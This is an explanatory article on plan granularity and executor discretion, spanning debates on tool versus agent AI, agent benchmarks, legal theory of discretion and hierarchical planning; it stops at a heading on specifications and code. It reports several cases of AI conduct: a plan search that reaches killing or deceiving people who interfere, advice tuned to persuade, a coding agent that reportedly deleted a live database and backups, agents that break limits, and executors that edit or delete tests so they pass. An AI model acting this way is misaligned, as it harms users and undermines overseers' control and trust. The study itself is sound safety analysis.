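# How detailed an AI-generated plan must be before its executor needs no judgment

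## Plans, planners and executors

A plan is a description, written in advance, of the steps meant to achieve a goal. AI systems now write plans for people, ordinary programs and other AI systems to carry out. The system that writes a plan is the planner, and whoever or whatever carries it out is the executor. A planner can spell out every movement or name only the main stages, and the executor has to supply whatever the plan leaves out.

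An executor's primitive actions are the ones it can perform without breaking them into further steps, and they differ between executors. "Phone the bank" is a primitive action for an office manager but not for a program that can only read and write files. An AI system that writes software may have just a few: open a file, replace some text, run a command. Any larger step needs a refinement, which is one way of carrying out a step, or a whole plan, through more detailed steps and finally primitive actions. Most steps have many refinements. A plan's granularity is how close its steps are to the executor's primitive actions, ranging from fine-grained (close) to coarse (far). The same instructions can therefore be fine-grained for an experienced accountant and coarse for a trainee. The choices that a plan leaves to its executor are the executor's discretion.

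### Two coarse steps

Suppose an AI system writes a plan for opening a small medical clinic, and the first step is "secure funding". To carry out that step, the executor has to work out how much money the clinic needs, pick a source, apply to it and agree on terms. The choice of source affects how the clinic will operate. Private investors may want a share of the profits and a say in which treatments it offers, while a public grant may require it to serve a particular district.

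An executor that chooses a bank loan must still pick a lender, decide whether to forecast the likely or the hoped-for number of patients, decide whether to offer the founder's house as security, and decide what to say if the loan officer asks about a lawsuit against one of the doctors. With five lenders, three possible forecasts and two kinds of security, the loan alone has thirty refinements. The instruction "secure funding" allows all of them, including some in which the clinic misleads its bank.

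The other example comes from software. A test is a small program that runs part of a larger one and compares the result with what the test's author expected. A plan for preparing a new release might contain the step "fix the failing tests". One level down, the executor runs the tests, finds the cause of each failure, changes something and runs the tests again.

An executor can often change several different things to stop a test from failing. For example, a shop's billing program might be tested with two items at 1.12 each, taxed at 5 percent. The program rounds the tax on each item and gets 2.36, but whoever wrote the test rounded once, on the sum, and expected 2.35. The executor can change how the program rounds, change the expected figure, make the test tolerate a difference of a penny, or delete the test. Any of these would stop the failure, but which is correct depends on the tax rules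 and on what the shop's owner wants, and neither is in the plan.

### Tools that plan and agents that act

AI safety researchers came to the division between planner and executor through a proposal to make very capable AI less dangerous by letting it write plans but not act. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the proposal in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of smarter-than-human AI. A reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

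Karnofsky contrasted agents with what he called tools, and his model for a tool was Google Maps. The program scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, which the driver can follow, alter or ignore. Both tools and agents begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed body of data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool gives its user a summary of A, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well. Programmers can build a tool instead of an agent wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which Karnofsky thought possible for most existing software. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to trick anyone, since neither of its two steps is an instruction to make P large in the world.

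Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a loop that runs through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and reports the best. Yudkowsky objected that no program can do this for hard problems. Real planners use shortcuts to search only a small part of the possibilities, so what they find depends on those shortcuts as well as on how they score outcomes.

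Reporting the result also raises problems. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. If a programmer therefore rewards the planner for reports that people understand and that prove accurate, the planner has something new to optimise. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of how that could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, the program reports that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient's suicide ends the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky also conceded that he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain by routing an AI's plans through a human.

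That last point came up again in a written conversation between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. Yudkowsky held that "it is the search itself that is dangerous" once the search is strong enough. Ngo asked about a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system uses to select its plans. A plan scores well because following it would change the world in the desired way. If killing the people who might interfere would lead to more paperclips, then a strong enough search for plans that yield paperclips can arrive at killing them, whether or not the searching system can act. Yudkowsky added that it makes no obvious difference to safety whether an AI sends a DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or a person reads it off the screen and retypes it into an email. A speaker in *What's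 Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* similarly thinks the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, not in the AI that decides and acts.

This argument is based on how search works, and no experiment supports it. It shows that a human who merely passes the plan along is not a safeguard. To show the same for a human who reads the plan and can refuse it, Yudkowsky also needs the premise that people often cannot understand such plans, which is plausible for protein sequences but less so for bank loans.

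Later in the conversation, Ngo imagined training a planner so that only the broad details of its plans get through, to minimise anything in them that might work against the people who use them. That would make the plans coarser and move decisions from the planner to the executor.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, K. Eric Drexler (2019) went further than Karnofsky and questioned whether advanced AI needs to be a single agent at all. Drexler expected a growing collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, that together could do anything a general intelligence could. One of the report's examples is translation, where the task ends once the system has translated the text it was given. Even if the system had more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person, scheming about the world beyond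 the text would not help it do this task. Developers who optimise the system for quality and efficiency also discourage such scheming, because it would waste computation.

Drexler treated planning as one more service. In his sketch of an engineering design system, one component talks with the client, another turns the client's wishes into technical specifications, and a third generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. No component has the job of steering the world as a whole. Drexler expected competition to favour AI systems that act directly in tactical matters such as missile guidance or financial trading, where speed counts. Strategy is slower, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders would have little reason to give up the choice. Even a goal as broad as curing cancer could be divided among separate systems that develop techniques,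 run experiments, model biological processes and help allocate money, under human oversight.

Drexler also had a remedy for manipulative advice. Let V(a) be the expected result if the client applies advice a, V₀ the expected result if the client ignores it, and p(a) the probability that the client applies it. A system that chooses its advice for the results of giving it is maximising

p(a) · V(a) + (1 − p(a)) · V₀.

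Whenever V(a) is larger than V₀, the system can raise this sum by raising p(a), for instance by playing down the risks. Drexler's proposal amounts to maximising V(a) alone. The objective then no longer depends on the probability of acceptance, so the system has no incentive to persuade. The client may still receive bad advice, but only if the system misjudges the options.

### Connecting a plan maker to a plan executor

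The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, used the word "service" for any AI system that does a particular task within set limits on its time, resources and what it delivers. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked why nobody would simply combine several services into an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to do almost any intellectual task.

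Shah answered with two bounded services. A plan maker thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and a plan executor takes the unfinished plan and carries out its next step. Shah claimed at first that the pair would not have convergent instrumental subgoals, which are aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding interference, that help with almost any long-term goal. Dai questioned this. Someone might ask the plan maker for a plan to cure cancer, and the plan could involve human extinction and deceiving anyone likely to object. A human reader could reject such a plan, but Dai was picturing a developer in a hurry who removes whatever makes the plans suitable for human readers and has the system write them "for direct machine consumption".

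Shah conceded this point and moved the subgoals "one level up", from the service that wrote the plan to the plan itself. Shah felt that this made them easier to deal with but couldn't say exactly why. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, doubted that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" a safe goal to give to software, and took the report to mean that people should break it into narrower tasks. After rereading the report, McCluskey decided that senior officials would probably have a planning service that could handle such broad goals, and would restrict access to it.

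Dai then asked why someone couldn't connect a plan maker to a plan executor, and connect that to the internet so that it can call on other services. Shah thought that Drexler would not count the result as an AGI agent, and personally saw two differences. First, nobody has trained the combined system towards one long-term goal, so what it pursues depends on what its user asks of the plan maker. Second, people can inspect the plan before anything happens, or check it against a model of what humans would approve of. Shah granted that this does not clearly solve any major problem.

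Shah's answer gives reasons why the pair might be easier to supervise, but no reason to expect that people would refrain from building it or would keep reading the plans. Drexler does not seem to have counted on their restraint. He wrote in a retrospective, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, that dangerous agents of superhuman intelligence could arise "with relative ease" in the future the report describes.

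Ngo had raised a different difficulty in *Comments on CAIS* (Drexler's "comprehensive AI services"). More powerful services are harder to make safe individually, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single unified agent. Ngo argued that many tasks do not divide cleanly. Writing the comments, for example, required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind nearly all the time. A service that assigns work to the others would need broad knowledge of the world and might itself be dangerous. Ngo also expected people to drop out of the process, since a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's implementation of it.

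The dilemma also applies to a planner and its executor. A weak executor can manage only simple steps, so the planner must supply the detail. An executor strong enough to carry out a step like "secure funding" without further instructions is a second powerful system that somebody has to make safe.

Most of this debate concerned the planner, and the executors in it have little to decide. Karnofsky's driver follows a line on a map, and the person in Yudkowsky's example copies out letters. Shah's plan executor carries out the next step, but if that step is "secure funding", it has to choose a lender, write a forecast and perhaps answer a question about a lawsuit. Drexler's V(a), the expected result if the client applies the advice, also depends on how the client applies it, which a coarse plan leaves open. Even if the planner only plans, a simple script may not be able to carry out the plan,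 and the executor may have to pursue a goal to fill in the rest.

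## What choices a plan step can leave open

A plan step leaves a choice open when its executor can carry it out in at least two ways. The executor's discretion therefore depends on what it can do as well as on the plan's wording. An executor that can apply to only one bank for a loan has no choice of lender, even if the plan doesn't name one. The ways of carrying out a step can differ in method, order, timing, which object or person the step concerns, what counts as finished, what the executor may spend or damage, and what happens if the step fails. A planner can settle one of these and leave the rest open.

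### Six kinds of open choice

The easiest open choice to see is the choice of method, such as whether to seek a loan or a grant for the clinic, or whether to change the shop's billing program or its test.

Order and timing can change the result even when the method stays the same. An executor that applies to five lenders at once can compare their offers, while one that applies to them in turn may have to accept or refuse each offer without knowing the next. In the billing program, an executor might edit the expected figures in twenty tests to match the program's rounding, and only then read the tax rules and find that the rounding was wrong. Once it corrects the rounding, all twenty tests fail again.

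Often the executor also has to work out which object or person the planner meant. If the funding step mentions "the bank", that could be the founder's own bank or one that specialises in medical loans. "The failing tests" could be the three that fail on one programmer's laptop or the forty that fail on the company's server.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured the effect of such gaps on AI agents that maintain software systems. They worded each of 69 tasks, such as deleting old versions of a file or restarting a program, in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how uniquely they identified its object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to systems that other people use. In runs where the agents acted, they did what the user intended and nothing more 67.9 percent of the time when the instruction fully named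 the object, but only 8.6 percent of the time when the reference was as vague as "the old one". Vagueness about the action lowered the figure less, from 50.9 to 29.4 percent.

Ji and colleagues think that agents can recover from a vaguely worded action if only one object fits, but have to guess if the object is missing. This comparison depends on how vague the researchers made each part, and there is no common scale for comparing the vagueness of verbs and nouns.

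A step can also leave open what counts as done. The executor might consider the funding secure when a bank makes an offer, when the founder signs, or when the money arrives. It might consider a test fixed when it passes once, or only when it passes on every machine the company uses. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deletes information from detailed task descriptions to see how AI agents cope, and points out that some deletions leave no visible gap. Without the ages, a request for all users between 18 and 34 becomes a request for all users. An executor would have no reason to ask about ages and would return every user.

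A plan can just as easily omit limits on what the executor may spend or damage. "Secure funding" leaves open whether the executor may offer the founder's house as security, and "fix the failing tests" leaves open whether it may delete a test that other programmers rely on. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS in which a coding agent was reportedly working on a task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for trying out changes. Its instructions didn't confine it to the copy, and it deleted the company's live database along with backups.

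*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks, each in a full version and in versions that blurred or left out the goal, the background information or the limits. The limits covered which actions the agent could take, which data it could open and what it had to preserve. With full instructions, agents completed 77.0 percent of runs. Without the goal they completed 13.8 percent, partly because some stopped to ask a question and nobody answered. Without the limits they completed 77.5 percent, but every completed run broke a limit that the agent did not know about.

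Huang and colleagues deliberately put forbidden tools within the agents' reach, so the result does not give the rate of such breaches in ordinary work. It does show why missing limits are hard to notice. An executor without a goal usually fails to finish, which someone will see, but one without limits still finishes, and its work looks like a success until somebody checks what it did along the way.

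The last kind of choice is what to do when a step fails. If every lender refuses, the executor can ask for less money, offer the house as collateral, turn to investors, postpone the opening or report back to the founder. If a test still fails after several attempts, it can disable the test or delay the release. A planner that describes only how things should go leaves all these choices open, and they tend to come up after the easy, harmless options have failed. Pu and colleagues sort missing information into goals, constraints, inputs and context, and Ji and colleagues sort it into action, object and environment, but neither scheme has a category for failure.

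Some gaps do no harm, because the executor fills them correctly. Pu and colleagues tested this by running agents several times on 233 shortened versions of office tasks. The agents reliably worked out what was missing in only 15. They failed every time in 146, and the outcome varied from run to run in 54. The other 18 had turned into different tasks. The researchers had favoured deletions that looked important and hard to guess, so harmless gaps are probably more common in ordinary instructions.

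### Discretion in legal philosophy

Lawmakers, like planners, write instructions that others must apply to cases nobody has seen yet. In the 1960s the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished three things people mean when they say an official has discretion. They may mean that applying a standard takes judgment. A sergeant ordered to take the most experienced soldiers on patrol has this kind of discretion, because the sergeant must judge which soldiers those are. They may mean that the official has the final say, like a referee whose decision nobody can overturn. Or they may mean that no standard set by the authority binds the official on that point, which Dworkin called strong discretion. A sergeant ordered to take any five soldiers has strong discretion, but others can still criticise a stupid or spiteful choice.

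An executor told only to "secure funding" has strong discretion over where the money comes from, because the instruction contains no standard for preferring a bank to an investor. The executor must still obey the law against deceiving lenders. If the step were "secure funding on terms that let the clinic treat patients who cannot pay", the executor would have a standard but would need judgment to decide which terms meet it. The step may also leave open whether the executor has the final say. If the founder has to sign the loan agreement, the executor can only propose a loan. An executor with the power to sign could misread even a narrow standard and commit the clinic to a loan that doesn't meet it.

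Dworkin drew these distinctions to attack the view that judges have strong discretion wherever the legal rules don't settle a case. He held that broader principles still bind them. Standards outside a plan may similarly bind its executor. The plan for the software release does not mention the tax rules, but the shop has to follow them, and they may determine how the program should round. Changing the expected figure to match a faulty program is a mistake if such standards bind the executor, but it is one of several permitted ways to carry out the step if only the plan does.

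Dworkin's main target was the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart wrote the essay *Discretion* (2013) for a Harvard discussion group in 1956, and it stayed in his colleagues' files for more than half a century. Shaw explains in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* that Hart placed discretion between whim and the application of a clear rule. Someone who takes a martini rather than a sherry only because they like it better is not exercising discretion, because they do not claim that the choice is wise. Someone who needs to sharpen a pencil and finds a knife, three spoons and two forks in the drawer is not exercising discretion either, because the knife is the only sensible option.

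Hart's example of real discretion was a young hostess deciding whether to use her best silver knives at a dinner party. The knives are beautiful but heavy and blunt, some guests may find them showy, and an elderly judge with shaky hands is coming. She wants both a pretty table and comfortable guests, but she has no rule for ranking one above the other, and she cannot be sure how the evening will go with or without the knives. An experienced friend could give reasons for calling her decision wise or unwise, but could hardly call it right or wrong.

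When choosing a lender, the founder wants a cheap loan, wants it soon and wants to keep control of the clinic, but often no single offer is best on all three counts. A standard that rules out some options can still leave this kind of choice among the rest. Dajović illustrates this in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited* by adapting Dworkin's example of a sergeant. An order to send three experienced soldiers rules out novices, but if the platoon has more than three experienced soldiers, the sergeant still has to weigh their fitness against their knowledge of the terrain.

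Hart also distinguished discretion that lawmakers grant openly from discretion that appears only when someone applies a rule. A legislature that requires "due care" knows that courts will have to decide what care is due. A more specific rule may seem to leave nothing open until an unforeseen case arises. Plans can contain both kinds of discretion. "Choose a suitable lender" openly leaves a decision to the executor, while "Borrow from a local bank" looks definite until the only willing lender is a credit union or the local branch of a foreign bank.

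The second sort of gap comes partly from language. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the plain cases the core of a word's meaning and the unclear ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, someone has to decide whether the word applies, because logic alone doesn't settle it. "Fix" has a penumbra too. Correcting the rounding plainly counts as fixing a test and deleting the test plainly doesn't, but it is unclear whether making the test tolerate a one-penny difference counts.

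In his later book *The Concept of Law*, Hart gave two deeper reasons why rules leave gaps. People cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not settled what they want in an unforeseen case until it comes up. A founder may have no view on borrowing from a tobacco company until one offers a loan.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected that even the core depends on purpose. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, retells Fuller's example of a military truck, in perfect working order, that some citizens want to put in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, yet Fuller thought that nobody could tell whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for. Similarly, some programmers write a test for a feature that does not exist yet and leave it failing as a reminder. The test is certainly failing, but an executor that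 makes it pass by any quick means defeats its purpose. If Fuller is right, clear words alone cannot guarantee that an executor has nothing to interpret. Dajović notes that Hart later accepted part of this, agreeing that an obvious purpose can settle a case that the words leave open.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) applies the legal idea to AI training, where people and models judge AI outputs by a set of written principles. The principles often conflicted or favoured neither output, so the judges had to use discretion. Even where the principles agreed, the human judges often went against them. A written standard may therefore not settle every case, and the person applying it may not follow it even when it does.

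### Length, precision, difficulty and freedom

A long plan can still leave choices open. A 400-step recipe might fix everything except how much salt to add in the last step, "season to taste". If the cook can choose from ten amounts, the recipe has ten refinements. A ten-step plan with two ways to carry out each step has 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The one-step plan "run the tests" has one refinement if the executor has a single command for running them.

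Precision is also a poor guide to how much choice a step leaves open. "Spend exactly 500,000" fixes the amount, but the executor can spend it on an X-ray machine, rent or advertising. Adding decimal places would not narrow those options. "Make all 212 tests pass" is equally precise, but an executor could do it by rewriting the tests.

A step can also be difficult without leaving any choice open. In a chess position where exactly one move forces checkmate, the instruction "play the move that forces mate" has one correct answer, so two executors that carry it out correctly will play the same move. Finding that move may still take a lot of work. If the mate takes three moves and each side has about thirty legal moves at every turn, there are 30⁵, or roughly 24 million, possible sequences.

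The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argued in *Difficult Choices* that rational choice theory treats all hard decisions as hard calculations, because the only difficulty in maximising a value is calculating how to do it. Hart's hostess has no formula for her decision, but the choice of a loan would become a calculation if the planner supplied a formula that scored each offer on cost, speed and control. The executor might need days to gather the figures, but it would not have to decide how much the founder's independence is worth.

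An instruction can also leave a choice that needs no judgment, such as "take any seat". In *Picking vs. Choosing*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein credits Ullmann-Margalit and the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser with distinguishing choosing, which people do for reasons, from picking, which they do when indifferent between the options. In Ullmann-Margalit's example, a guest offered a bowl of identical sweets has a reason to take one but no reason to take any particular one. *The Concept of Picking* describes the hand's movement to one sweet or another as a causal process unrelated to reasons.

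A planner can check whether a choice requires judgment by imagining that the executor makes it by rolling a die. If nobody would have grounds to complain about any result, the executor can pick any option without using judgment. The executor's own indifference isn't enough, because an executor may see no difference between two lenders when the founder would see a large one.

### Intelligence, choice and goals

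A step needs intelligence if the executor has to search or reason to carry it out. It leaves a choice if it has more than one refinement. It needs a goal if the executor has to choose among those refinements based on what each would lead to. A step with only one refinement therefore cannot need a goal, but all other combinations of these three properties occur.

| Step | Needs intelligence | Leaves a choice | Needs a goal |
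|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | No | No | No |
| Play the move that forces mate | Yes | No | No |
| Take any seat | No | Yes | No |
| Write down any prime number with fifty digits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Season the soup to the guests' taste | Very little | Yes | Yes |
| Secure funding | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The instruction already determines the chess player's move, even though the player has to search for the checkmate. For positions with few pieces, a program can look the move up in a precomputed table. The entry for "secure funding" assumes that some funding sources would serve the clinic worse than others. If the founder would be equally happy with all of them, the executor could pick one arbitrarily, as it would pick a seat.

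## Does any way of carrying out the plan work, or only some?

How carefully an executor must choose depends on whether every way of filling in the plan's details would be acceptable or only some. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that develops programs to work out sequences of actions, have defined this difference precisely, though they did so to make planning faster.

### High-level actions and reachable sets

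A long plan contains too many primitive actions for a planner to consider them one at a time. Jason Wolfe's Berkeley thesis, *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, uses the example of earning a PhD, which may take millions of actions as small as reading a word or striking a key. In hierarchical planning, a program first assembles a short plan from high-level actions, such as giving a conference talk, and fills in the details later.

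This saves work only if the program can determine whether the short plan would succeed before it has the details. A primitive action has a known effect, but "secure funding" could leave the clinic in different positions, depending on whether it gets a loan or a grant. In 2007 the computer scientists Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Wolfe proposed describing a high-level action by the whole set of states it could lead to, where a state describes everything in the world that the planner keeps track of.

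Let F(p, s) be the reachable set of plan p from starting state s, meaning every state in which some complete refinement of p would end. For a plan with two steps, a and then b, the planner takes each state that a can reach and collects everything that b can reach from there:

F(ab, s) = the union of F(b, s′) over all s′ in F(a, s).

Let G be the set of acceptable outcomes. If F and G have a state in common, some refinement of the plan succeeds. This follows almost directly from the definition. It was harder to let a planner prove that a successful refinement exists without working through the refinements.

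The exact set F is often too hard to compute, so the planner uses two estimates. The lower one, F⁻, contains only states that the plan can certainly reach. The upper one, F⁺, omits only states that the plan certainly cannot reach. If F⁻ overlaps G, the planner commits to the plan, and if F⁺ does not overlap G, it drops the plan. Otherwise it refines one step and checks again. Once it has committed, it picks an acceptable final state and works backwards, choosing an intermediate state as the target of each step. In 2008 Marthi, Russell and Wolfe added costs to the method, so a planner can also prove that a high-level plan has the lowest cost of any available.

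Some plans have no refinements. Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, treat each high-level step of a moving robot as a set of paths, such as all paths that stay in one region of the floor and end in another. They point out that one can easily write a sequence of these steps that contains no path, because the second step starts somewhere the first cannot end. A clinic plan that reads "borrow the money from a bank, then spend the grant" has the same defect.

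### Angels, dice and adversaries

The overlap test assumes that the planning agent will settle the open choices in its own best interest, which is why Marthi, Russell and Wolfe called their method "angelic semantics". According to Ribeiro's *Angelic Processes* (2014), angelic choice first appeared earlier, in the theory of automata and Turing machines. A program can implement it by backtracking, which means trying one option and, if that fails, undoing it and trying another. A planner can backtrack freely while it is only calculating, but an executor cannot always undo an action such as signing a loan agreement.

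If the executor chose by rolling a die, an overlap between F and G would show only that success was possible. The probability of success would depend on how many of the refinements end in G. If an adversary made the choices, the plan would be certain to work only if all of F lay inside G. In the lecture slides *Acting with Nondeterministic Models*, Nau (2025) explains that people may plan without probabilities because nobody knows them or because they want a guarantee that covers every possible outcome.

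Usually the executor makes some of the choices and the environment determines others. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2023), in *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, call the agent's choices angelic and the environment's "devilish". In their example, a car has to cross a small network of roads, and a tyre may go flat on any stretch. The short route has one stop, with no spare tyre, and a longer route has three stops, each with a spare. The short route is a weak plan, which succeeds if the environment's choices are favourable, and the longer route is a strong plan, which succeeds whatever those choices are.

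The instruction "drive to the destination" allows both routes. Suppose a tyre goes flat on one stretch in ten. The long route always succeeds, while the short one succeeds 90 percent of the time, because only a flat on the first of its two stretches strands the car. An executor that chose between them by coin toss would arrive 95 percent of the time, and one that considered the risk of a flat would take the long route and always arrive. Even an executor trying to fail would arrive at least 90 percent of the time, unless it also controlled the tyres.

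### Handing the plan to a separate executor

Marthi, Russell and Wolfe had in mind a single agent that plans and then makes the remaining choices itself. They did not consider a separate executor making those choices, but their sets can describe that case too.

If F lies inside G and the executor cannot get stuck partway, the executor can ignore the goal. It can choose by rolling a die, by habit or in alphabetical order. Even an executor that tried to spoil the plan could finish only in an outcome in G. If F only partly overlaps G, someone must choose among the refinements. The planner can do this by adding detail, or it can leave the choice to the executor, which may or may not need to pursue the goal to make it.

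The condition about getting stuck is needed because F contains only the end states of complete refinements. Suppose the executor uses the founder's savings to pay a deposit on a building, then finds that no bank will lend the rest. The executor is stuck and the savings are gone, but it has not reached any state in F.

A planner can show that some refinement works by finding one state that is in both F⁻ and G. To show that every refinement works, it must show that all of F⁺ lies inside G, because the executor might reach states that F⁻ omits. A planner can therefore prove that it could carry out a plan successfully itself and still have no grounds for giving the plan to a goal-blind executor.

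The answer also depends on what G requires. The lecture slides *Automated Planning* give two refinements of the high-level action of going from home to San Francisco airport. Both get the traveller there, which is enough if G requires only that, but if the traveller has to catch a nine o'clock flight, perhaps only the faster one is acceptable.

### Sixty-four ways to open a clinic

Suppose the plan for the clinic has three steps: secure funding, rent a building and hire a doctor. If the executor knows four refinements of each, it can carry out the plan in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. Suppose also that two of the four are acceptable at each step, whatever the executor does at the other steps. Then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 64 ways succeed, and an executor that chooses uniformly at random succeeds 12.5 percent of the time.

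We can measure both the plan's freedom and the selection it requires in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equal halves. The plan can be carried out in 64 ways, so it has log₂ 64 = 6 bits of freedom. Only 8 of those ways are acceptable, so it requires log₂ (64/8) = 3 bits of selection, meaning the executor has to halve the options three times to be left with only acceptable ones. If the planner fixes the first step by naming an acceptable source of funds, 16 ways remain and 4 of them succeed, which leaves 4 bits of freedom and 2 of selection.

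If all 64 ways of carrying out the plan were acceptable, the plan would be just as coarse, with the same 6 bits of freedom, but the executor could use any of them and would not need to select. A plan's coarseness therefore does not determine how much selecting the executor must do.

Steps in real plans often interact. Suppose instead that each of the four funders pays only for a clinic in its own district, that each district has one suitable building, and that two of the four doctors are acceptable. There are again 4 × 1 × 2 = 8 acceptable ways out of 64. No funder is better than another, so naming one does not help. Only 2 of the remaining 16 ways succeed, and the executor still has to supply 3 bits of selection. It would be better for the planner to leave the funder open and specify that the building must be in the funder's district. That also leaves 16 ways, but 8 of them succeed.

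| Plan | Ways | Acceptable | Freedom (bits) | Selection needed (bits) | Success at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 64 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 12.5% |
| Independent steps, good funder named | 16 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 25% |
| Districts must match | 64 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 12.5% |
| Districts must match, funder named | 16 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12.5% |
| Districts must match, and the plan states this | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
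| Every way acceptable | 64 | 64 | 6 | 0 | 100% |

These figures count every refinement equally, but real executors are not equally likely to choose each one. A goal-blind executor that always applies to the first bank in the directory may succeed every time or never.

Robots face longer chains of choices. In the slides *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning*, Wolfe, Marthi and Russell list the decisions of a robot that tidies a room: which object to put away next, how to arrange the cupboard, where to stand, where and how to grip the object, and how much effort to apply at each joint. Because these decisions depend on one another, a robot that settles them strictly from the top down may find no way to carry out its early choices, and its result can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

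### Refining one step at a time

Now suppose another tenant takes the building in one of the four districts. The funder for that district still pays, so an executor that applies there completes the first step exactly as written. But it can spend the money only in that district, which now has no suitable building, so it has to go back and find another funder.

In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang (1991) studied when a planner can avoid going back in this way. A hierarchy of more and less detailed descriptions has the downward refinement property if, for any problem that has a detailed solution, every high-level solution can be filled in without returning to a higher level. The four districts had this property until one of them lost its building. Bacchus and Yang also found conditions that a program can check quickly and that guarantee the property for planners whose high-level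 descriptions leave out some of each action's requirements.

The property assumes that the problem has a solution and that the planner's model of the actions is correct. It guarantees only that at least one possible refinement at the next level is good. The executor still has to find a good one, so the property is not enough for a goal-blind executor.

The property seldom holds in practice, as Bacchus and Yang noted in a longer report, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*. They let p be the probability that a plan at one level can be filled in at the next, so the property holds when p = 1. If p is 0.9 at each of five levels, independently, an executor that cannot go back gets through all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Searching is hardest at intermediate values of p, where many plans are dead ends but it takes a lot of work to find out which.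 In experiments with two planning programs, Abstrips and AbTweak, planning in levels helped only if most high-level plans could be filled in. Otherwise it sometimes slowed the search.

Bacchus and Yang found that it is usually better for p to rise as the detail increases, because a planner then wastes less effort on plans that fail at the last moment. The clinic's planner should therefore settle the building first if suitable buildings are scarce and funders are plentiful.

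In their model, the planner also has more to search when steps interact. If filling in one step means finding k actions with b options for each, the planner may have to examine about bᵏ sequences. For r steps, the total is about r · bᵏ if none of them interact and bʳᵏ if they all do. With one choice among four options at each of the clinic's three steps, that is 12 sequences without interaction and 64 with it.

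A stronger condition allows an executor to choose freely. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) compares two descriptions of the same domain, using the example of a parcel that must go from a warehouse to a café. The high-level description contains three routes and the action "deliver". The low-level one contains individual roads, closures, unloading the parcel and getting a signature. A refinement mapping links the two by assigning a small program to each high-level action and a low-level condition to each high-level fact. For instance, "delivered" means that the parcel has been unloaded and someone has signed for it.

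The high-level description is a sound abstraction of the low-level one if two conditions hold. A high-level action must be possible exactly when some refinement of it is possible, and every completed refinement must change the high-level facts as the high-level description specifies. In the example, the plan "take route A, take route C, deliver" meets both conditions, and the driver can take any open roads along each route and still make the delivery.

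Banihashemi and colleagues proved that under a sound abstraction, if one refinement of a plan achieves a condition, then all completed refinements achieve it. They also proved that however the executor has carried out the earlier steps, it can still carry out the next one, provided that some refinement of the whole sequence can be carried out. A planner can therefore choose refinements one by one without going back. If a separate executor carries out the plan and F and G overlap, then all of F lies inside G, so the executor can make the remaining choices without knowing the goal.

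The theorem covers only conditions that the high-level vocabulary can express. The delivery example has no term for noise, so it doesn't distinguish a quiet road from one that passes a hospital at night. The proof also assumes a fixed set of refinements and no surprises from the environment. It covers only completed refinements, so a driver could still enter a road from which no open road leads on. In their work on uncertain environments, Banihashemi and colleagues explicitly require that the agent can always execute each high-level action to completion.

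Finding a sound abstraction is difficult because someone has to prove that the high-level model correctly describes the starting facts, the requirements and the effects of every action. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) develops a way to compute suitable abstractions automatically, but restricts the low-level programs to a simple class.

Language models can also draft these abstractions. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, to merge actions such as booking a hotel and booking an Airbnb into "book accommodation". It did well on simple cases, but was better at merging the actions than at adjusting the facts that went with them. The researchers checked its output with planning software and human experts, but did not prove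 it sound. Mistakes about the facts matter because the executor is free to choose any refinement only if the facts are right. For example, a description that records only whether a room is booked omits whether the booking can be cancelled, which matters if the traveller may have to cancel.

### Specifications and code

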